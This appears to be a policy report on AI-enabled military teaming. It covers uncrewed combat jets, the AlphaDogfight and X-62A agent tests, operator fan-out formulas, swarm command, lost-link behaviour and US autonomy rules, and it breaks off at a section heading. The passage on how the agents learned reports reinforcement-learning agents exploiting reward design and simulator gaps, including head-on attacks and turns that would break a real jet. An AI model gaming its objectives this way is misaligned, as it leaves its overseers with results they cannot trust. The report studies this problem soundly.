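By early December 2026, public evidence showed that an uncrewed jet could fly most of a mission by itself, take an order from a person in another aircraft or on the ground, and fire a missile when told to. In the Australian test, such a missile destroyed a real target. However, the targets didn't fight back, and the tests were planned long in advance. None of these demonstrations showed a busy fighter pilot directing several uncrewed jets against enemies who were shooting at them and jamming their radios, which is what the programmes are intended for.

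In Boeing's announcement, reproduced in *Ghost Bat Teams with Wedgetail and Super Hornet to Destroy Fighter Drone*, a company executive called the Ghost Bat "a mature combat capable CCA". One successful missile shot is good evidence that the parts work together, but it doesn't show that the aircraft is mature. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) more modestly called the Ghost Bat one of the first aircraft of its kind to hit an aerial target with a live weapon. FlightGlobal notes that many rival designs shown at air shows in 2025 were still only concepts.

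### Teams on the ground

Armies and navies have experimented with similar teams. In 2021 the US Army fired live ammunition from a stand-in for its planned Robotic Combat Vehicle, which was intended to accompany crewed vehicles. The news site Breaking Defense listed the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord ships among programmes still experimental in 2023. There is less public evidence of working combat teams on land and at sea than in the air.

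The air is mostly empty, so an uncrewed jet can usually fly where it is directed. A ground vehicle has to tell a ditch from a shadow and decide whether grass is firm enough to drive on. According to a chapter on sensors in Williams and Scharre's volume, the vehicle's software builds a three-dimensional map as it moves, because a single view leaves too much hidden. The map also has to show how easy the ground is to cross, since a path and a field may both be passable but the vehicle can go faster on the path. A ground team therefore puts much of its work into movement, which an air team can largely take for granted.

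If an uncrewed ground vehicle's software doesn't recognise what is ahead, the vehicle can stop and ask a person in the crewed vehicle to look. A jet flying at 250 metres per second travels 7.5 km in the 30 seconds that such a conversation might take, and it has to follow some course in the meantime. Stopping is less helpful under fire, because a stationary vehicle is easier to hit and a rocket fired from close range arrives long before anyone could answer.

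Hills and buildings also interrupt radio links more often on the ground, so the crewed vehicle may have to stay close to the robotic one to keep control of it. Staying close reduces the protection the crew gains by sending a machine ahead.

### Plans for larger numbers

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to the National Law Review, the small office that runs the project will plan the command, recommend how the services should divide their money for uncrewed systems, and test a faster way to buy them. The services will still do most of the buying.

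*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November set the timetable for the command. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" that provide lasting combat power while costing less than the enemy has to spend. This mission covers how the military gets and sustains its machines, but does not specify how many of them one person should direct or which decisions that person should keep.

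The command doesn't exist yet, and its powers are uncertain. According to the National Law Review, the president can set it up under existing law, although the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, but Vincent reports that a new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress. Both agree that Hegseth's wider plans may need legislation, since he wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with a more limited role in buying equipment. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the November memorandum.

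On 1 October 2026, acting Army Secretary Adam Telle told the Army to speed up the fielding of several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal year 2028, which begins on the day the new command is due to start work. The list includes manned-unmanned teaming and autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and equipment for breaching obstacles. Telle also ordered the Army to create units for autonomous systems and expand the career fields of the soldiers who work with them.

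Supplying the vehicles may be easier than training people to operate them. Apache crews steered a Gray Eagle in tests in 2012, but AviationPros found that teaming was still new to many pilots more than a decade later. Project Agincourt's leaders planned to give the services instructions on robotics careers by 4 December 2026. A soldier who starts training for one of those careers in early 2027 will have less than a year of practice when fiscal year 2028 begins.

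## What have tests of AI in air combat shown?

The missile tests of 2025 and 2026 showed that an uncrewed jet can fire a missile when a person tells it to. Researchers have also tested whether software can fly an aircraft in combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began with simulated dogfights in 2019. It later put the software in a real F-16 and is now preparing for long-range fights between groups of aircraft.

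### The AlphaDogfight Trials

A dogfight is a close-range fight in which each pilot tries to get into position to hit the other. For the AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams each wrote an agent, a program that flies the aircraft by itself. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how their laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator. The agents fought the laboratory's own programs and then one another, and in August 2020 the winner fought a human pilot.

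Each fight involved two simulated F-16s armed only with guns, and nobody had to pull a trigger. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was within about one degree of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second as

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance in feet. The damage rate was therefore 1 at 500 feet and fell to zero at 3,000. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw.

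The winning agent, Falco, came from a small company, Heron Systems. It beat "Banger", an F-16 instructor pilot with more than 2,000 flying hours, 5–0. Most of the fights ended quickly, as the aircraft first passed each other. In the last one, Banger took the fight down towards the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier agents had often crashed, but Falco stayed above it and won. Five fights is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation because, according to Pope and colleagues, Lockheed Martin's second-placed agent also beat a graduate of the same instructor course 5–0.

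The conditions were unrealistic in ways that helped both sides. The agents received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. Banger sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset, so he didn't endure the forces of hard turns. He could also change his tactics between fights, while the rules barred the agents from learning during the event, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*.

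Falco relied heavily on shots from ahead. To prevent collisions, US training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other and restrict near-head-on shots. The simulator didn't enforce these rules, and both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger said his training had made him reluctant to fly that way. The rules wouldn't apply in a real war, so the agent's tactic was legitimate. But a pilot who misjudges a head-on pass may die, while an agent that does so in training loses one of billions of simulated fights.

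These passes are also very short. If both aircraft fly at 250 metres per second, they cross the damage zone, from 3,000 feet to 500, in about 1.5 seconds, which gives a person time for perhaps one or two corrections. Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second and beat rivals that seemed to do so 50 times a second, so its advantage wasn't simply that it acted more often. Heron's lead developer credited Falco's smoother flying, which kept the opponent inside the one-degree cone for longer.

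### How an agent learns, and why it can fail in flight

The best agents used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives data about the situation, such as the positions and speeds of both aircraft. It then chooses an action, such as a movement of the stick, and receives a numerical reward. Over many fights, training makes the actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents.

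A new agent almost never gets its opponent into a one-degree cone, so a reward for damage alone would teach it very little. Lockheed's team therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as pointing towards the opponent. The choice of rewards affects what the agent learns. Two parts of the agent specialised in shooting, and their rewards did not depend on getting behind the opponent. They learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Training rules for pilots forbid head-on attacks, but the agent was not given that rule and learned to make them without being programmed to.

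An agent can learn to win in a simulator by exploiting differences between the simulated aircraft and the real one. The early simulations had no rules to stop agents from exceeding the F-16's structural limits, and engineers added them shortly before live flights, according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024). Without those rules, an agent could have learned to win with turns that would damage a real jet. Real sensors also give late or imprecise readings, and a real opponent may do something that no opponent did in training.

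Even tiny differences can matter, because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one. Lockheed's team ran the same agent on two kinds of processor and found that its outputs differed by about one part in a million. At 50 actions per simulated second, these differences built up until they reversed the results of some fights. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places. The differences between a real F-16 and a simulated one are much larger, and engineers can't remove them this way.

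### The X-62A

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), put agents into the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force modified for experiments. According to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025), agents flew it 12 times in December 2022. ACE's agents fought at close range, and agents from an Air Force laboratory fought beyond visual range. All their opponents were simulated, so an error could endanger the X-62A but not a second aircraft.

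The X-62A made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, according to Defense News (2024). During that time, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. Making so many changes in under a year is impressive, but it also means that safe flights in December are only limited evidence that the software flown in September was safe.

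That September, the X-62A fought an F-16 with a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to nose-to-nose encounters, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*. Agents in the AlphaDogfight simulator had regularly passed within 500 feet. Two pilots on board the X-62A could switch between agents or turn them off, but never had to take over.

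The pilots were a weaker safeguard than this suggests. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, the aircraft would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, and a pilot could hardly have noticed and corrected a sudden wrong turn in that time. The safety of such a test therefore depends largely on work done before take-off. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study for a similar flight test, called for the team to plan every scenario and try it in simulation beforehand, with the safety pilot as the last line of defence.

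Officials declined to say how often the X-62A won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the purpose was to show that the team could test such agents safely, according to Defense One (2024). This was a sensible aim for a first attempt, but it means the public evidence of an agent beating a human pilot still comes from simulators.

Engineers have since tested separate software to keep the X-62A within safe limits. The software, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A person flew the aircraft in these tests, but the same software could in principle restrain an AI agent.

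### Fights beyond visual range

Long-range missile fights have gradually replaced dogfights as the main form of air combat, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). Precise aiming matters less in these fights because the missile steers itself. The difficult choices include when to fire and when to switch on the radar, which can reveal the aircraft's position.

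In 2025 the Swedish company Saab tested Centaur, an AI agent for long-range air combat, on its Gripen E fighter. The German company Helsing had developed Centaur using reinforcement learning. The agent first flew on 28 May, and by its third flight, on 3 June, it was flying against a Gripen D with a human pilot. The Gripen E got targeting data from its own sensors and from a radar plane. Centaur manoeuvred the jet and signalled to its pilot when to fire simulated missiles. In some runs the team cut off the command data to see how well the agent performed without it, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

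Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer and a test pilot, said afterwards that "it is not a given" that a human would beat an opponent with AI support. His opinion is informed, but it comes from one of the developers and isn't a measured result. The companies also described the firing step differently. Saab said Centaur cued the pilot to fire, while Helsing said in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* that Centaur "issued fire commands". The difference had no consequences in a test with simulated missiles, but with live ones it could determine whether the pilot or the software decided to shoot.

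*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, reported that tests of the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force addressed the first gap in April 2026, when an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Even if every attempt succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about one in ten.

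Lockheed has also used the X-62A to test software for evading missiles, which Army Recognition describes as a last-resort escape option. The uncrewed jets in the report's opening scene would need something similar.

DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is developing AI for long-range fights between several aircraft. It will use ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit that lets the pilot flip a switch to hand control to an AI agent or take it back. The first of these jets was flying under AI control by July 2026, according to DARPA (2026). Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern war and how far people could trust it there.

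### Measuring pilots' trust

ACE's stated purpose was to increase trust in combat autonomy, so its researchers needed a way to measure trust. In 2021 they put pilots in the back seat of an L-29, a small jet trainer, at the University of Iowa. An agent chose the manoeuvres and a safety pilot in the front seat carried them out, so that the agent seemed to be flying. The pilot in the back had the separate task of managing a wider battle. Sensors recorded his physical responses, and the researchers could compare his attention to that task with how often he looked outside to check on the agent.

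This measure is more informative than a questionnaire, because pilots may say they trust an agent and still keep checking it. But it shows only whether pilots rely on the agent, not whether they are right to. A pilot with automation bias could look relaxed and work well while a faulty agent flew him into danger. The tests would also need to include some agents that make mistakes, to show whether pilots check those more often.

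Trust in one skill doesn't automatically extend to others. After losing to Falco, Banger said it would be dishonest to claim that he distrusted the AI's fine control of the aircraft, and that he would be glad to have an autonomous aircraft take the risky head-on shots against an enemy. He was trusting its flying and aim, and he was imagining a case in which everyone already knew who the enemy was. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the AI-flown X-62A in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and his ride likewise showed confidence that it would fly safely.

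### The system that pulls up at the last moment

Fighter pilots already let one automatic system take control from them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the jet's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If it calculates that the jet is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It needs no input from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

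Pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that kept interrupting them would be annoying and possibly dangerous. The Air Force therefore requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a crash, according to Air Combat Command, and the system meets this requirement mainly by waiting before it intervenes.

Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, with its wings level. If it pulls up at 5 g, it will drop about another 140 metres before levelling out. If the pilot plans to pull up at 400 metres, a system that acts at 500 metres will interrupt him every time. One that acts at 150 metres, 1.5 seconds from the ground, will do so only if he has failed to pull up. The late trigger prevents most false alarms but leaves no time to get the pilot's permission.

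Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots between late 2014 and about 2019, and the total is probably higher now. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. One of the pilots saved was a student who had lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre. These rescues happened in ordinary service, so they are stronger evidence of reliability than a few dozen planned test flights.

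Auto GCAS's record doesn't transfer to combat agents, because their task is different. Auto GCAS follows fixed rules, acts for a few seconds and avoids terrain that is mapped and doesn't move. Avoiding the ground is also almost always the right decision. An agent in a dogfight controls the jet throughout, against an opponent who is trying to deceive it, and attacking at all may be wrong.

### Skills the tests did not cover

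The tests are good evidence that software can manoeuvre a fighter and time its moves well. In simulators with perfect information, it did both better than expert pilots. The tests provide almost no evidence that it can identify a target, because the organisers had already chosen the opponent. An agent that intercepted whatever its sensor detected could have made all 27 intercepts of the T-38, as could one that reliably told friends from enemies.

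The first trials deliberately focused on dogfighting. Tim Grayson, a DARPA director, said in 2020 that it suited them because it was a "closed-world problem", with fixed rules and a clear goal. He thought machines were still a long way from the intuitive judgment needed to manage a battle. Software has improved a great deal since then, but the published combat tests haven't measured that judgment.

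The X-62A showed one kind of restraint when it kept its distance from the crewed F-16, a limit that engineers can express in feet. It is much harder to write a rule for an aircraft that approaches without answering the radio, since its pilot may be attacking, lost or trying to surrender. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was an easy target, and better flying or aim would not have saved it.

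A test of these skills would mix hostile, friendly and civilian aircraft, give some of the friendly ones broken transponders, and count every wrong attack as a loss. It would also include fights in which the best choice is to leave. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent could win only if its opponent was destroyed or flew too low, so it gained nothing by letting an opponent go.

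## Who is in command when there are many machines or no radio link?

Most of the air-combat tests put an AI agent in a single aircraft. A pilot who directs several uncrewed jets has to divide her attention among them and may lose contact with some during the fight. She still commands a jet she can't reach, but she can influence it only through the orders it already has. Another person may also be giving it orders.

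### How many vehicles one person can direct

Suppose a pilot takes 20 seconds to give an uncrewed jet its next task, and the jet can then work by itself for 60 seconds before it needs her again. In those 60 seconds she can attend to three other jets for 20 seconds each and get back to the first one just in time. She can therefore direct four. This number is called fan-out, and the general formula is

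fan-out = NT / IT + 1

where NT is neglect time, the time a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and IT is interaction time, the time a person needs to get it working well again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out from the share of a person's attention that each robot demands. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, showed how to estimate both times from experiments with a single robot.

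The formula assumes that the pilot turns to each jet the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption by adding waiting time, WT, to the divisor:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each jet waits 20 seconds for the pilot's attention, fan-out falls from 4 to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5, so the pilot can direct two jets. In combat, a jet may need a new decision after only 10 seconds. Fan-out is then 1.25 with the waiting time and 1.5 without it, so the pilot can direct only one jet either way.

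She also has her own aircraft to fly. In the first example, each uncrewed jet takes 20 seconds out of every 80, or a quarter of her attention. If her own aircraft takes half her attention, she can direct two uncrewed jets instead of four. Even a ground operator with no aircraft to fly should probably not direct four, because the operator would then be busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

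Both versions of the formula assume identical vehicles that work independently, which poorly describes a manned-unmanned team. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each vehicle's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to the others. If an enemy attacks one of the four jets and its neglect time drops to 10 seconds, the team fails the test, because the pilot needs 60 seconds to attend to the other three. The average neglect time of the four jets is still 47.5 seconds, which gives a fan-out of more than three in the first formula. An average can therefore make a team look manageable when one jet needs attention sooner than the pilot can give it.

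### What operators miss

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version on 12 people, nine of whom had some experience as pilots. Each supervised four simulated aircraft that were attacking air defences. The amount of computer help varied, from a table of times and targets to a system that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of help.

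Most of the waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed them. Waiting for this reason averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds of waiting for the operator to finish with another aircraft. The most automated system still lost 36% of its predicted capacity. One version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the aircraft that needed them at that moment. Only three people used each version, so the experiment is weak evidence about which kind of help is best. It is better evidence that faster controls alone won't solve the problem, because operators must first notice that an aircraft needs them.

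Researchers disagree about whether the basic formula overestimates how many robots one person can manage. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest manageable team is at least as large as the formula predicts. It can be larger because the times vary and software can choose which robot the person should attend to first. But *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reported a study in which the two most common models both overestimated fan-out. It explains this by distinguishing how long a robot can work by itself from how long its operator thinks it can. An operator who misjudges this time either checks too early and wastes attention or checks too late and leaves the robot in difficulty.

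These results are compatible if good scheduling raises the limit but people's misjudgments keep them from reaching it. The lower estimates are a safer guide for combat, because enemies try to make a vehicle's behaviour hard to predict.

Combat also changes the size of the team. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to report its colour and rate their workload. They tended to find a clip at least as demanding when the previous clip had two more drones as when it had the same number. This effect disappeared after large changes, though large increases made people less accurate. The volunteers only had to watch, so the experiment provides little evidence about giving orders. If the effect carries over,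 a pilot who loses one of her jets may not feel any less busy.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme seems to contradict these small numbers. At its final field exercise in November 2021, one person in a virtual-reality headset deployed 103 different ground and air robots during a single shift. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

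The commander of the 103 robots chose a tactic, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software picked nearby robots with the right cameras. The robots planned their own routes and could replace one another when their batteries ran low. An order to 20 robots therefore took about as much attention as an order to one. The fan-out formula still applies, but to groups instead of individual robots, and it limits the commander again if several groups run into trouble at the same time.

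Sensors measured the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm estimated their workload every five seconds. Of the 12,181 estimates, 377, or about 3%, showed overload. The share was higher when the commanders were busiest. On the day of the 103 robots, the team launched as many as it could at once to impress visitors. About 420 estimates came from that 35-minute period, and 70 of them, or about one in six, showed overload.

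The exercise was also easier than combat. The only two commanders had both helped to develop the system, and other people changed the batteries and watched for safety problems. Thirty of the robots available that day were simulated, and simulated robots always carried out their orders. Rain had earlier forced the team to run four of the 12 measured shifts entirely in simulation, in a hotel conference room. One commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job, but the headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated it with a model.

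In the OFFSET exercises, printed tags stood in for the enemy, and some could disable a robot by Bluetooth. The commander sat in a building near the mock battlefield and had no other duties. OFFSET is good evidence that a well-trained person in that position can run a large scouting swarm. It is much weaker evidence about a fighter pilot, who would have to make decisions about attacks while under fire.

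### Commands, plays and goals

The OFFSET commanders could manage so many robots partly because of the kind of orders they gave. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams describes a commander who selects a "play" and adjusts it slightly. A play is a manoeuvre that the team has worked out beforehand, as in American football. A person can also give a machine direct commands, or set it a goal with limits and let it work out the rest.

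*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes another system, tested at an earlier OFFSET exercise, in which the user sets goals by marking areas of interest on a tablet. The drones keep adjusting their paths to spend more time over those areas, and a drone that loses contact with the others continues to explore by itself. The researchers expected the system to spare the user from constant supervision, but they had not yet tested how much mental effort it saved.

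The table compares the three forms of order, using invented times and the first fan-out formula.

| Form of order | Example | Time to give | Time until the next order | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | "Turn left to heading 270" | 5 s | 5 s | 2 |
| Play | "Screen me to the north" | 10 s | 60 s | 7 |
| Goal with limits | "Look for launchers in this valley until 14:30, but stay west of the river" | 60 s | 300 s | 6 |

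The goal lasts much longer than the play but does slightly worse, because it takes a minute to give. Olsen and Goodrich make the same point with an imaginary robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might work by itself for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its user would be worse off. The pilot can avoid this by preparing the goal before take-off, when she can easily spare a minute, and starting it when she needs it.

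Each form has a weakness. A direct command is of little use once the link fails, a play may not suit a situation nobody practised, and a goal can leave out something important.

"Attack missile launchers in the valley" is a bad order. It doesn't define the valley's boundaries, so the jet might attack a launcher across a border. It has no time limit, so the jet might attack after a ceasefire. It doesn't describe a launcher well enough to exclude a fuel truck, and it sets no conditions for stopping.

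A better order would set the boundaries of the area and allow attacks only between 14:00 and 14:30. It would describe the type of launcher and require two different sensors to agree on it. It would require the jet to abort if it detected people or civilian vehicles within 300 metres, if the target turned out to be a wreck, or if anyone recalled it, and it would specify what to do if the link failed. Each condition prevents a particular mistake but also gives the enemy a way to block the attack. For example, smoke might keep the two sensors from agreeing, and an enemy who learned about the 300-metre rule could park a bus beside the launcher.

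### Can a machine follow mission command?

Many armies already use mission command, in which orders state a goal and leave the method open. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace it to the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who gave his commanders general directives because the battlefield had become too large for detailed orders. The uncrewed jet needs freedom for the same reason, since the pilot can't follow everything that happens around it.

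But mission command depends on the subordinate's understanding of why the order matters. Suppose an officer has to hold a bridge so that a brigade can cross it. If the brigade crosses somewhere else, a good officer will realise the bridge no longer matters and will move, or at least ask. Software given only the location and the time limit will keep guarding the bridge. Its commander could add a condition for this case, but she would have to think of it first, and mission command is useful largely because it covers cases nobody thought of.

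The German army also put great effort into educating its officers and testing them in realistic exercises, so their commanders could expect them to use their freedom sensibly. Simulations could give a pilot similar experience of an uncrewed jet, but a software update could make some of that experience outdated. An officer can also answer for the choices he makes within his orders, but a jet cannot, so people remain responsible for its choices. Giving the jet a goal with limits therefore looks like mission command but works more like a detailed order written in advance.

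Simonetti and Tripodi worry that modern networks are weakening mission command even among people. A senior leader who can watch a distant fight live may be tempted to direct it, acting less like a coach and more like a chess player. Uncrewed vehicles could strengthen this temptation, because they will carry out a general's detailed instructions as readily as a pilot's. A force used to working this way may put little thought into its advance orders, and then have to rely on them when an enemy jams the network.

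### What the vehicle does when the link fails

An uncrewed vehicle first has to detect that it has lost its radio link. Silence may mean that an enemy is jamming the radio, that a hill is in the way, or that the pilot has nothing to say. Engineers can make the pilot's equipment send a regular signal and have the vehicle treat the link as lost when the signal stops for a set time. A limit of 5 seconds will cause many false alarms from brief interruptions, but with a limit of a minute, a jet flying at 250 metres per second will travel 15 km on its old orders before it reacts. The link can also fail in only one direction, so that the pilot sees the jet making a mistake but can't tell it to stop.

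Once the jet has concluded that the link is gone, it has five main choices.

| What the jet does | Military cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | The team loses it for the mission | Friendly air defences mistake it for an attacker |
| Circles and waits | It uses fuel and delays the mission | The enemy finds an easy target |
| Continues without attacking | It may find a target and be unable to report it | It enters an area that has since become off limits |
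| Attacks a target already approved | It may waste a weapon on a target that no longer matters | The approval is out of date, and nobody can cancel the attack |
| Attacks a new target that it chooses | It may use up weapons that the team needs for something else | It attacks the wrong object, or attacks after the fighting has stopped |

The enemy can exploit whatever the jets do when they lose contact. If they all go home, a cheap jammer can remove a whole group from the battle. If they start choosing their own targets, a jammer or a broken radio can set off attacks that nobody ordered at that moment. Before shooting has started, such an attack could turn a tense encounter into a war, so returning is usually the better choice. During a major battle, commanders may accept more risk to keep the jets fighting, although the US directive on autonomous weapons limits what they can allow.

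Letting the jet attack a target the pilot has already approved is a possible compromise, but whether it works depends on the target. A bridge will still be there in an hour, although people may have come near it by then. A truck-mounted launcher that drives at 10 metres per second could be anywhere within 600 metres after one minute, an area of about 1.1 square kilometres. After five minutes it could be anywhere within 3 km, an area of about 28 square kilometres. If there is one similar-looking civilian truck for every 10 square kilometres, the first area contains about 0.1 of them on average and the second about 2.8. After five minutes, the jet may therefore have to choose among several trucks, although the pilot approved an attack on only one.

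She could limit the problem by making her approval expire after, say, a minute. A moving target needs a shorter limit than a bridge. Even within that time, the jet would still have to check that the object matches the one she approved.

A jet can also try to restore the link first, for example by climbing above the hill that blocks the signal. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET swarm, in which robots that couldn't reach the command station directly could receive tasks through other robots, and some robots took up positions as relays in large buildings. Relaying messages makes a lost link less common, but an enemy who can jam one radio may be able to jam nearby radios too.

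A named commander should approve the lost-link settings for each mission, because nobody can correct the jet while the link is down. Otherwise the jet will follow defaults that its engineers chose without knowing about that day's battle.

### Handing over control

Several people may direct the same jet during one flight. A ground operator might supervise take-off, then hand control to a fighter pilot, who later hands it to a battle manager on a radar plane. In Australia's missile test, the operator on the E-7A took over the Ghost Bat in flight before authorising its shot.

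A hand-over can go wrong because two people think they are in control, or because each thinks the other is. In a safer procedure, the pilot offers the jet, the battle manager accepts it, and the jet then confirms the change to both. Until then, it obeys only the pilot. If the link fails halfway through, everyone can assume the pilot still controls the jet.

The battle manager also needs to know what the jet has been told. Otherwise he could repeat the mistake of the Patriot director who readied his launchers while they were in automatic mode, for example by telling a jet to "continue" when the pilot had already approved an attack. If every approval lapsed at the hand-over, he would have to look at the target and approve the attack again. That might take 5 or 10 seconds, which matters little when nobody is in range but could lose the team its first shot in a fight.

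Two people can have good reasons to give the same uncrewed jet different orders. The pilot may see a missile coming and tell the jet to turn away, while the battle manager sees a bomber escaping and tells it to attack. If the jet obeys whichever order arrives last, the result depends on whose radio is slower. If it obeys the more senior person, it may follow the one with older information.

One solution is to let only one named person authorise attacks, but let anyone in the team stop them. This is sensible when a wrong attack would be worse than a missed one. But one mistaken or forged message could stop the whole team from firing while it was under attack. The team could reduce that danger by accepting only stop orders that apply to one particular jet for a short time.

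### Recognising a friend

A jet that has lost its link and is flying home can look like an attacker because it heads straight for a defended base and doesn't respond to calls from its controller. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 faced a similar situation.

A transponder that works separately from the control link might still identify the jet. Commanders can also agree in advance on a return route with a set height and speed, but this works only if the air-defence crews know the route. If the route never changes, an enemy who learns it could send a missile along it.

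Vehicles from different makers create further problems even when every link works. If two drones find the same tank but their software can't exchange plans, both may attack it. Neither may attack if each follows a rule that leaves the tank to the closer drone and calculates that the other is closer. They may also report it as two tanks.

A copied report can be more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose each drone's software mistakes a farm truck for a missile launcher one time in five. If two drones look independently, both will be wrong one time in 25. But if the second drone copies the first one's report, the chance that both are wrong stays at one in five. The operator sees two drones agreeing in either case, so the display should show where each report came from.

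### Delta and the American systems

Ukraine deals with much of this through Delta, software that gives its forces a shared picture of the battlefield. CSIS reports that Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas. It grew as units asked for more, and now helps keep drones out of one another's way, identify friendly forces, stream live video and send secure messages. It combines data from drones, satellites, microphones, allied intelligence and civilians, who send reports through a chatbot. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, so a separate system for each maker would be almost impossible to manage.

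The United States has more money, but its command systems are less unified. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a formal programme, which gives it a more permanent place in the budget. The decision also made Maven, in effect, the core of the Pentagon's plan to connect all the services. But the Navy and the Air Force are still developing their own versions of such a system. The Army also has a Maven contract, but it is pursuing a separate command system with teams led by Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Drone makers add to the fragmentation by supplying control software that works only with their own products.

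Maven's original purpose also differs from Delta's. According to CSIS, its developers built it for intelligence and targeting, not to plan missions, manage airspace or coordinate thousands of drones in real time, so expanding it to do these things will be difficult. A commander could use Maven to find a target without knowing whose drones were flying near it.

CSIS makes a good case that Ukraine's approach is more practical, but it also argues for the United States to build a similar system. It gives no figures on how often either side's drones collide, attack the same target twice or hit friendly forces. A shared system can also spread mistakes. If someone in Delta wrongly marks a friendly vehicle as hostile, every unit that relies on the shared picture may see it marked that way, whereas separate systems might keep the error within one unit.

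Even with Delta, a typical Ukrainian strike takes several people for each drone. Delta mainly helps those crews work alongside thousands of others. For one person to direct many drones, the drones themselves would have to need less attention.

In May 2026 the US Army brought major defence companies together at Fort Carson to make their systems exchange data through open interfaces. If that succeeds, one company's control station could direct another company's uncrewed vehicle. Commanders would then have to specify which station controls the vehicle, because more than one could send it instructions.

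## What does the US directive on autonomous weapons allow when there is no time to ask?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to choose and attack targets without a person approving each shot. It sets a general standard of human judgment and requires the military to test weapons and train their operators. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them. Many weapons that defend against fast attacks are exempt from this review, so the exemptions cover many of the cases where there is no time to ask.

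### Which version is in force

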